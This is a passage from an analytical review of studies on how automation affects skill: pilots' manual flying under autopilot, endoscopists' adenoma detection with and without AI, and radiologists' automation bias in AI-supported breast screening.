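None of these researchers tested the same pilots before and after they moved to automated aircraft, so how much skill any one pilot lost is unknown. How quickly pilots recover their skills is also uncertain. Puentes cited work in which pilots returning from a break regained up to 75% of their proficiency after five minutes of practice. That is quick for a refresher course, but the crew of Air France 447 had less than five minutes to respond to their emergency.

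### What regulators require and what they recommend

For decades, regulators have limited how long pilots may go without flying, partly on the basis of the 1971 experiment. According to Werfelman, US pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but only six months if they want to fly on instruments. These limits don't control how much of each flight a pilot leaves to the autopilot.

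In September 2013 an FAA-backed working group of regulators and industry experts published a report on flight-deck automation. *Pilot Training Improvements to Address Automation Dependency*, a paper that the United States and three other countries submitted to ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, in August 2019, summarises the report. The group listed manual handling among the weaknesses of airline crews. A later update found manual flying errors in 92% of the accidents worldwide from 2009 to 2016 that involved control of the flight path.

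That percentage is drawn only from accidents, so it cannot show whether pilots in general have become worse. AVweb's *Automation Erodes Pilot Skills* gave a lower figure, about 60%, from early results of what was apparently the same project, and it has the same weakness.

In January 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the FAA for not knowing how often airline pilots flew by hand and for not making sure that airlines' training focused enough on manual flying.

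The FAA's binding rules cover training. US airline pilots must fly a set of manoeuvres by hand in an advanced simulator, in both initial and refresher training. The manoeuvres include arrivals and departures, slow flight, a bounced landing and recovery from a full stall. Pilots must also handle false airspeed readings by ignoring them and setting the nose angle and engine power. This training addresses several of the problems on Air France 447 fairly directly, but it does much less for the skills that were weakest in Casner's test, such as finding one's position without a map.

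The FAA's advice on manual flying during ordinary passenger flights is not binding. Its circular AC 120-123, issued in November 2022, recommends that airlines give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand and avoid overly prescriptive automation policies.

The European Union's regulator, EASA, has gone no further than making recommendations. Its bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (SIB 2013-05R1, 2025), which updates one from 2013, is headed "This is information only. Recommendations are not mandatory." EASA encourages airlines to include manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on passenger flights. It wants each airline's manual to set out when pilots may practise, taking account of weather, traffic, workload and the crew's experience. EASA judged that the problem did not justify a binding safety directive.

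EASA also distanced itself from the American circular, AC 120-123, which it read as opening the way to extensive manual flying in normal operations. It asked for a careful assessment before any such change. The two agencies therefore agree that pilots need practice but differ over how much of it should happen with passengers on board.

The 2019 paper asked ICAO to find out how widespread dependence on automation was and whether its training standards needed changing. It pointed out that ICAO's standards omitted many of the simulator manoeuvres the FAA required.

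An ICAO-sponsored working group had completed a study of the subject by May 2024. According to Massy-Beresford and Broderick's *ICAO Study*, the group concluded that many pilots relied too much on automation and lacked basic hand-flying skills because training and guidance had not kept up with the technology. The conclusion placed no obligation on airlines or governments. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from a regional safety group for the Americas, gives airlines more practical suggestions, but these are also voluntary.

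### Why pilots still leave the autopilot on

Pilots seem to want more practice. AINonline's *Pilots Speak Out on Automation in EASA Survey* (2013) reported that 80% of 151 respondents thought basic manual and cognitive flying skills declined without practice. IATA later surveyed 5,650 people and found broadly the same. These opinions can't establish how much skill pilots have lost, especially as the 30 pilots in the earlier test overrated their own skills. They are more useful as evidence of what pilots do at work and what stops them from practicing more.

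Airline pilots don't do much hand-flying. RASG-PA cites data from three large airlines whose pilots flew manually for an average of less than five minutes per flight. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 28% of respondents to the IATA survey reported recent manual flying only during take-off and landing. Just 1% reported any in high-altitude cruise, where the Air France 447 crew had to take over from the autopilot.

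Company policy is one obstacle to manual flying. AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency* reports that only 36% of pilots in IATA's 2019 survey said their airline supported manual flying without restrictions, though 70% of the Latin American and Caribbean respondents said their airline allowed it under certain conditions. According to EASA, some European airlines require full automation at all times except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

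Another obstacle is flight-data monitoring. Airlines routinely run recorded flight data through software that picks out unusual events, such as an approach that was too fast or too steep. A pilot flying by hand is usually less precise than the autopilot and so is more likely to trigger an alert.

Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (December 2025) reports on the most recent international survey, which suggests that this worries pilots a good deal. Sunjoo Advani, who runs a training consultancy, developed the presentation of the survey's results with Kathy Abbott of the FAA. One respondent wrote that pilots "don't want to show up as being the bad guys". Others wrote that many airlines discourage or forbid manual flying on passenger flights, and that inexperienced pilots practise less than experienced ones. If that last observation is right, the bigger danger may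 be that new pilots never acquire manual flying skills, rather than that experienced pilots lose them.

Advani's survey was small and did not include ordinary pilots. The respondents were training managers and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines, who can describe company policy reliably but know about pilots' fears only second-hand. All the European respondents said their airlines practised manual flying both in simulators and on passenger flights, which is hard to reconcile with EASA's description of airlines that require full automation. Advani doubted some of the European answers and planned a completely anonymous survey for 2026.

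Airlines have reason to be cautious, because practice on passenger flights can go wrong. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 crew who chose to fly a manual approach to East Midlands airport in England in fairly easy weather. They had set the flight director incorrectly, so it did not prompt them to descend and they ended up slightly high. They switched it off and continued on raw data. The pilot could not keep the approach stable, the aircraft lost too much speed, and its tail hit the runway, causing substantial damage. An airline could take this as a reason to forbid such approaches, or equally conclude that its pilots needed many more of them, since the crew had begun with only a small error and plenty of room to correct it.

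EASA wants airlines to use flight-data monitoring to check whether manual flying is making flights less precise. This is sensible, but it also gives pilots another reason to leave the autopilot on. As a compromise, RASG-PA suggests that airlines tolerate wider variation from crews who are practising, until they improve, and reassure them that they will not be punished for hand-flying.

### Whether the rules have improved pilots' skills

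No published study appears to have measured whether any of these rules or recommendations made pilots better at flying without automation, and accident rates can't show whether they did. Ebbatson and Haslbeck collected their data before most of the measures existed. Lubold and colleagues tested the effects of time away from flying and did not compare pilots trained under different rules.

In Advani's survey, 30% of respondents admitted that they knew little about how well their own pilots could fly by hand. At one airline outside Europe, a separate analysis of flight data found that 25% to 30% of pilots began using the rudder heavily after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. These flights did not necessarily end in bad landings, so monitoring only for bad outcomes could miss the habit.

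A proper test would not be especially difficult. The pilots in the 57-person Munich study already had four simulator sessions a year. An airline could add a short approach on raw data, a navigation task and an unfamiliar instrument fault to each session, and score them the same way every time. It could then relax its limits on hand-flying in one fleet a year before the others and compare the scores.

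## Colonoscopy with AI: a Polish study and a Norwegian trial

Clinics that perform colonoscopies already keep a running measure of performance of a kind that airlines lack. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while checking the lining for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the doctor can usually remove them during the examination. A laboratory then confirms the type of polyp. The clinic can use these results to calculate the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma.

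A doctor's adenoma detection rate matters because it predicts patients' risk of bowel cancer. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, cite research in which each extra percentage point in the rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of bowel cancer appearing between examinations. They also cite evidence that endoscopists miss up to 26% of adenomas, typically small or flat ones. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, think the rate predicts cancer because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel.

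The AI analyses the camera's picture as the doctor works and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, sometimes with a sound. The doctor decides whether it is a polyp, and still has to steer the camera and expose the bowel wall behind its folds, because the software cannot mark a polyp the camera doesn't show.

### What AI adds while it is switched on

AI has mostly improved detection in randomised trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. Results from ordinary clinics have been more mixed. At Stanford, where Zhou works, the rate was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without, and the unit stopped using the system after a three-month trial.

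The largest study in ordinary clinics did find a benefit. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 randomly chosen US Veterans Health Administration facilities that were given AI with 97 that were not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. Dominitz had expected the weaker doctors to gain most, but doctors at every level gained about equally, according to *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* in GI & Hepatology News.

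It is less clear whether these gains prevent cancer. In a randomised trial of 1,356 patients in Taiwan, Hsu and colleagues found adenomas in 58.5% of patients with AI and 53.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI helped doctors find more adenomas of 5 mm or less but made no significant difference for larger ones. Neither the Taiwanese nor the Veterans study found that it helped with sessile serrated lesions, another kind of polyp that can lead to cancer. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer bowel cancers or deaths with AI. The American Gastroenterological Association has made no recommendation for or against using AI.

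### Detection without AI at four Polish centres

All these studies measured what doctors find with AI running. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked at examinations done without it. Four Polish centres installed AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021. They were taking part in a randomised trial, so the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers used past records to compare examinations done without AI during about three months before installation with those done during the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the AI.

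The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, working without it, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma in the second period were 0.69 times the odds in the first, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 0.53 to 0.89.

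The doctors still found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per examination. They found six cancers before they began using AI and eight afterwards. These numbers are too small to rule out a dangerous decline in detection, but they suggest the doctors were mainly missing less serious growths.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That sounds more like complacency carried over from the days with AI than a lost ability. The timing also suggests complacency, since three months is a very short time to lose a skill built up over decades. These doctors also kept practising the skill, because nearly half of their examinations in the second period were without AI.

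Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offered a more benign reading. Doctors who can rely on AI to spot polyps may put their effort into other things, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They called this "skill reallocation" and thought it unsafe only if hospitals let doctors' skill at finding polyps without AI lapse. The Polish study did not measure how well the doctors exposed the bowel wall, so there is no direct evidence that they redirected their effort there.

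In the same set of letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried. They cited an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was running, as if they were waiting for a box to appear. This could plausibly become a bad habit, but the experiment recorded doctors while they were using AI, so it does not show that they kept searching less once it was off.

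### Other explanations for the Polish result

The study had no group that never used AI, so other changes that winter could also help explain the result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists who had symptoms or other medical reasons for a colonoscopy. They examined 1,382 such patients in the second period, with or without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the result. People who had been waiting longer may have had less urgent complaints and fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have worked faster. The study has no record of how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which Zhou considers an important gap.

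The patients in the two periods differed somewhat. The second group included more men, who have more adenomas, but it was also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and adenomas become more common with age. The researchers adjusted for sex and age, but they divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over. They did not know why more than a third of the patients in each period were having the examination. The first period fell mostly in autumn and the second mostly in winter. With only one period in each season, nobody can separate a seasonal effect from the effect of AI.

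Some of the fall may be a return to normal after an unusually good autumn. The published counts show how uneven it was:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, working without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58/197) | 21.0% (33/157) |
| 2 | 21.7% (43/198) | 20.9% (23/110) |
| 3 | 39.7% (79/199) | 27.6% (53/192) |
| 4 | 22.9% (46/201) | 19.0% (36/189) |

The two centres with the highest starting rates fell furthest, as would be expected if those high rates were partly luck. Budzyń and colleagues mention this possibility, but also suggest that centres with low rates had less room to fall. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, whose drop could easily be chance. There is no obvious reason why AI would harm women's detection five times as much as men's.

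The examinations with AI provide a partial check, because the same doctors performed them over the same months. With AI, they found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%), which was no better than they had done alone in the autumn, and possibly worse (odds ratio 0.80, 0.63 to 1.02). In an earlier randomised trial, the same AI system had raised detection by about a fifth. If it did so in Poland too, and the doctors' own skill had not changed, they would have found adenomas in about 21% of these patients without AI (25.3 divided by 1.2). In the patients they did examine without AI during those months, they found adenomas in 22.4%. A change in the patients could therefore account for the whole result.

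Deskilling could also explain it, if the doctors had become worse at things AI can't do for them, such as exposing the bowel wall. The Polish data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real.

### The Norwegian trial

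Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Yuichi Mori was also the senior author of the Polish study. Each doctor worked before AI, with AI and after its removal, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Seven were fairly inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The analysis covers 5,013 examinations.

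The trial measured the percentage of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, not the adenoma detection rate. Norway's national registry uses the polyp measure because it needs no laboratory result. The doctors estimated each polyp's size by comparing it with an instrument.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
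| Inexperienced | 31.9% (216/678) | 39.5% (257/651) | 36.3% (173/476) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| Experienced | 28.3% (304/1,075) | 26.7% (291/1,088) | 27.2% (284/1,045) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI (odds ratio 1.43, 1.11 to 1.84), while the experienced ones did not measurably improve. When they later worked without it, neither group differed significantly from its starting point, although Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last.

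The inexperienced group's 36.3% in the table mostly reflects which doctors were doing the examinations, rather than a lasting gain. Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, and those three had started with the lowest detection rates. The odds ratio, which adjusts for differences between doctors, shows almost no change.

It does not account for differences between patients, however, and these could be hiding a loss. In the last phase the inexperienced doctors' patients were older, with a median age of 61 instead of 56. Fewer of them had inflammatory bowel disease (15% instead of 26%), and doctors found far fewer polyps in patients with that condition. Both changes should have raised the score, but it stayed flat.

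On average, about 17 months separated the doctors' examinations in the first phase from those in the last. If doctors at this stage normally improve over such a period, a flat score could be a sign of never-skilling. But Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection levelled off after about 300 colonoscopies, so some of the seven may have had little left to gain. The trial had no comparison group that went through the same months without AI, so it can't show whether the seven would otherwise have improved.

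The experienced doctors' results are hard to interpret because they may hardly have used the AI's advice. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been unenthusiastic about the software, and report that some endoscopists found its sound disturbing. A doctor who ignores the boxes the software draws keeps searching as before, and so has no reason to get worse. Three of the six did worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, and three did better.

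### Why the two studies might disagree

The choice of measure could explain part of the difference. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian trial ignored polyps smaller than 5 mm, which are the ones AI mostly helps find. Doctors who had stopped noticing 3 mm adenomas would score worse on the Polish measure but the same on the Norwegian one. This would also fit the unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland. But the Norwegian measure includes serrated lesions, which the Polish one leaves out. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that deskilling might be worse for these lesions, because they take more mental effort to find. If so, the Norwegian trial should have been more likely to detect a loss of skill.

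The amount of exposure to AI doesn't explain the difference. The experienced Norwegian doctors averaged about 181 examinations with AI and the Polish doctors about 39, though that second figure excludes screening patients and the first 100 examinations at each centre.

How the AI was taken away may matter more. The Polish doctors alternated between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians lost it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear some time after the AI is removed. That is easier to believe if the doctors' attention lapsed than if they lost an ability. But the last phase of their study lasted months and they reported it as a single figure, so a poor first few weeks might not show in the average. The Polish arrangement is closer to what happens when a hospital's AI system breaks down for a day and doctors have to work without it.

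The two results are also closer than the labels "deskilling" and "no deskilling" suggest. The Norwegian trial was planned to detect a change of about five percentage points, and in its last phase the inexperienced group performed far fewer examinations than planned. Even for the experienced doctors, whose starting rate was 28.3%, the interval of 0.76 to 1.12 is compatible with anything from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%. The Polish interval of 0.53 to 0.89 overlaps with this one between 0.76 and 0.89, so a loss of roughly two to five percentage points would fit both studies.

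If the true effect were the same in both countries, a gap this wide between the two odds ratios would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The Norwegian trial is good evidence against a large, lasting loss in experienced doctors, but it does not rule out a modest one.

### A Japanese study and the dispute over it

A third study's results are closer to those of the Norwegian trial. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 patients in two matched groups of equal size, one examined with AI and one without. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI arrived kept up a higher rate without it, and weaker doctors showed no significant change. This study also had no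 group of doctors who never used AI.

Like the Polish doctors, these endoscopists worked both with and without AI, so if alternating were enough to cause deskilling, it should have shown up here. However, Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve naturally over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

Henry and East also noticed that doctors in the Japanese data found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, from equal numbers of patients. Henry and East suggested that the boxes might distract doctors with trivial polyps while more serious growths go unnoticed. This would be a problem with how doctors perform while using AI, rather than a loss of skill.

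In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group answered that the numbers were small, and that detection of advanced growths as a whole did not differ significantly (4.1% with AI and 4.7% without). The cancers also averaged about 2 cm across, so AI would have made little difference to finding them. The group thought it more likely that the patients differed in some way the matching had missed. That seems the better explanation, because an experienced doctor seems unlikely to overlook a growth that size just because the AI drew a box around a small polyp. But if unmeasured differences between patients were large enough to double the number of cancers, they could also have affected the detection rates that the group offers as evidence against deskilling.

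### Trainees who start with AI

The Norwegian trial excluded endoscopists who had performed fewer than 100 colonoscopies, so it provides no evidence about complete beginners, for whom never-skilling is the main risk. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled randomised trials and found that these doctors detect more adenomas while using AI, but none of the trials tested them afterwards without it.

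Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that an editorial published with the Veterans study raised the same worry, that AI might be a crutch that hides a trainee's lack of skill until someone takes the AI away. Dominitz himself wondered whether trainees would learn "to look for green boxes rather than to look for polyps".

### How a weaker control group could flatter AI

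If using AI makes doctors worse without it, many colonoscopy trials have the problem Wang and Baiocchi described. The same doctors work with and without AI, so any drop in their unaided detection adds to the apparent benefit. In Poland, after AI was introduced, the detection rate was 25.3% with it and 22.4% without it, an apparent benefit of 2.9 percentage points. Before AI was introduced, the same doctors had a rate of 28.4%, which is 3.1 points higher than their later rate with AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that a drop in unaided detection may account for part of the benefit in earlier randomised trials. It would also help explain why AI has often looked less useful in ordinary clinics. Zhou thought the idea hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's control group had been using AI.

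Two of the 2026 studies allow a check of this kind. The Veterans study compared facilities that received AI with facilities that did not, so doctors in the control group could not have lost skill from using AI on alternate days. Detection still rose by 4.9 percentage points more at the facilities with AI. That is less than the eight-point gap in the pooled trials, but the patients and clinics also differed, and the Veterans doctors were already finding adenomas in about half of their patients. Some trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, but weakened control groups are very unlikely to have produced all of it.

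In the Taiwanese trial, the same doctors worked both with and without AI. Their detection rate without it was 52.9% in the first half of the trial and 53.7% in the second, so there is no sign of a decline. However, this comparison would miss a quick drop in the first few weeks, because that would have lowered the rate in both halves.

Dominitz and colleagues did not test how well their doctors performed once the AI was switched off, and they list deskilling as an open question. The Veterans Health Administration has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year. Once the devices are in use, the 97 comparison facilities will no longer be a group that has never had AI. The agency could still schedule regular periods of work with the AI off and track detection with and without it separately, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend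 for hospitals in general.

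## Breast screening with AI, and what happens when the AI is wrong

The colonoscopy trials showed that AI can help doctors find more growths, but not that it prevents cancers. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, researchers followed 105,934 women for at least two years to count the cancers that screening had not caught. Their results are the strongest medical case for AI assistance.

Screening programmes look for breast cancer with X-ray images called mammograms. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each woman's images. Double reading finds more cancers than a single reading, but it takes a lot of work when only about five in 1,000 women screened have cancer. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists.

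### How the AI score sets the number of readers

The MASAI trial enrolled women at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each woman to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure.

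In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. At scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they had to read the images themselves before switching on the marks. The software put an extra flag on the riskiest 1% of examinations, and the radiologists had instructions to call those women back for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

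The first 39,996 women in the AI group show how well the scores sorted them:

| AI risk score | Radiologists per examination | Women | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 (about 1 in 5,000) |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 (about 1 in 210) |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 (about 1 in 14) |

The 7% of women with the top score had 85% of the cancers that the radiologists found. The table can't show how many cancers the radiologists missed among women with low scores, so the follow-up mattered.

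Lång and colleagues wanted the AI's score to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when told cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer cancers when told it was likely. The procedure therefore uses their tendency to lean on the AI, which helps as long as the scores are right.

### What the trial found

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women screened with AI and 262 among 52,872 screened without it. The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), at 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. The number of false alarms was almost the same, at 772 with AI and 765 without. Screening with AI took 44% fewer readings, 61,248 compared with 109,692.

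Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, therefore counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of a woman's last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group.

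That difference could be due to chance. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. But the researchers did rule out an increase of more than 20%, as they had set out to do, so halving the human reading of most mammograms did not lead to a large rise in missed cancers.

Gommers and colleagues also report that screening caught 80.5% of all cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. This comparison probably overstates the AI's benefit somewhat. The radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). The next screening would probably have found some of the other extra cancers, and a few might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, the AI group had no more of the low-grade,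 non-invasive cancers that are most likely to be harmless. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

Contrary to the overall trend, the radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers with AI (31) than without it (40). The difference could easily be due to chance, but lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram, so a falsely low AI score could be especially harmful. Hernström and colleagues considered whether the AI tends to score these cancers too low, and noted that an earlier study did not support the idea.

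Studies in other countries found similar results, although they did not randomly assign women. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that detection in Denmark's programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while the reading workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

### The radiologists' unaided reading

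The MASAI researchers did not test how well the radiologists read without AI afterwards, so the trial cannot show whether they lost any skill. The detection rate in the standard group offers an indirect clue, because the same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which. If working with AI had quickly made them worse without it, that rate should have dropped. It was 5.0 per 1,000, about the same as the rate Lång and colleagues give for the programme before the trial. Weaker reading in the standard group is therefore also unlikely to explain much of the AI's apparent benefit.

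Subtracting the figures in the first MASAI report from those in the second gives a rough comparison over time. In the standard group, detection fell from 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women among those who joined by late July 2022 to 4.6 among those who joined later. In the AI group, it rose from 6.1 to 7.2. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were getting used to the AI and perhaps trusting it more. Growing reliance could explain both changes, but so could chance, because the later period has only 59 cancers in the standard group and 94 in the AI group. Cancers that doctors confirmed late could also have made the split between the two periods less accurate.

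A modest loss of skill would be hard to see in these figures. Two radiologists read every examination in the standard group, so one could catch what the other overlooked. The radiologists also stayed in practice, because the roll of a die decided which sessions used AI and about half their sessions were without it. They would lose that practice in a hospital that uses AI for every woman, and Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported screening.

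### Experiments with wrong advice

MASAI measured the average effect of an AI that was usually right. Lång and colleagues warned that if such systems prove safe, radiologists may come to rely on them too much. To find out how doctors respond to AI errors, researchers have deliberately given them bad advice or chosen cases that the AI gets wrong.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists thought they were getting suggestions from a new AI system, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

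| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists scored about as they would have if they had accepted four in five of the AI's suggestions without being able to tell which were wrong. The very experienced ones accepted correct suggestions just as often but rejected wrong ones much more often. They still misread more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong.

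Wrong advice probably does less harm in a clinic than it did in the experiment. Almost a third of the suggestions in the main test were wrong, far more than in a system that hospitals use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, also notes that the researchers did not compare these results with the radiologists' performance without AI. Good suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column, which would make the gap larger than the harm done by bad ones.

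An eye-tracking study did make that comparison. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI system. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed 14 cancers and wrongly marked something on the mammograms of 14 women without cancer.

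Without AI, readers detected a median of 71% of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, or about ten. With the AI, which had marked nothing at those sites, they detected a median of 39%, or five to six. The AI's false marks did not mislead them in the same way. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the women with false marks when using the AI, up from 21% when they read the same images without it.

That improvement would be odd if the readers were just obeying the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman on whose images the AI placed three marks, with suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on her images without AI, and only two did with it. Perhaps the low scores reassured them.

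The readers may also have become less inclined to call anyone back by the second round, which would lower both detection and false alarms. Every reader worked without AI first, and no group read the cases twice without it, so the design cannot fully separate the AI's effect from that of a second reading. Still, a fall from ten cancers to five or six seems too big for the order alone to explain.

The readers' eye movements changed only slightly. On the cancers the AI had missed, they fixed their gaze on a spot 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, wrote in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the readers' visual search had "contracted". But a 6% change can hardly explain such a large drop in detection. More likely, the readers often looked at the cancer and decided it was nothing. The Radiological Society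 of North America (RSNA, 2025) reported another eye-tracking study in which AI improved radiologists' detection and helped them focus more on suspicious areas.

The Taib experiment is compatible with MASAI's good results because AI misses are much rarer in practice than they were among those 60 cases. Suppose an AI system marks 90 of every 100 cancers. At the rates Taib and colleagues measured, a reader would find about seven of the ten unmarked cancers without AI and about four with it. If the marks helped the reader find four more of the other 90, screening would still catch more cancers overall, but the women with unmarked cancers would have had a better chance of detection without AI.

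The third experiment used written cases instead of images. Qazi and colleagues (2026), whose randomised trial Sánchez describes, recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six cases and could consult suggestions from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. One group received the model's suggestions unchanged. For the other group, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. The physicians given the faulty suggestions reasoned less accurately, despite their training. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped at all.

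### Doctors also reject good advice

But doctors also reject AI suggestions. In MASAI, the radiologists called back only 39% of the women whom the AI had flagged as extra high risk, despite their instructions. Sometimes doctors are too sceptical. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports that the doctors who settled disagreements overruled the AI on some women who later turned out to have cancer. In about half of those cases, the AI had marked the right place.

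People may also trust other people too much. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that the odds of a second reader correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from AI as when it came from a person. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI reading first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI produced more false alarms.

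Making doctors better at telling good advice from bad is harder than making them more suspicious. According to RSNA, Dratsch suggested showing how confident the AI is, teaching users how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Explanations did little to help in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. When the predictions came with explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, a difference that could be chance.

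### Why this is automation bias, and how it could lead to deskilling

These three experiments show automation bias rather than deskilling, because the doctors had no time to lose a skill. Taib's readers had found most of the same cancers alone six weeks earlier. Dratsch's radiologists read mammograms from the same set well or badly depending on whether the suggestion was right. Qazi and colleagues assigned physicians to the two groups at random, so differences in prior skill are unlikely to explain the result.

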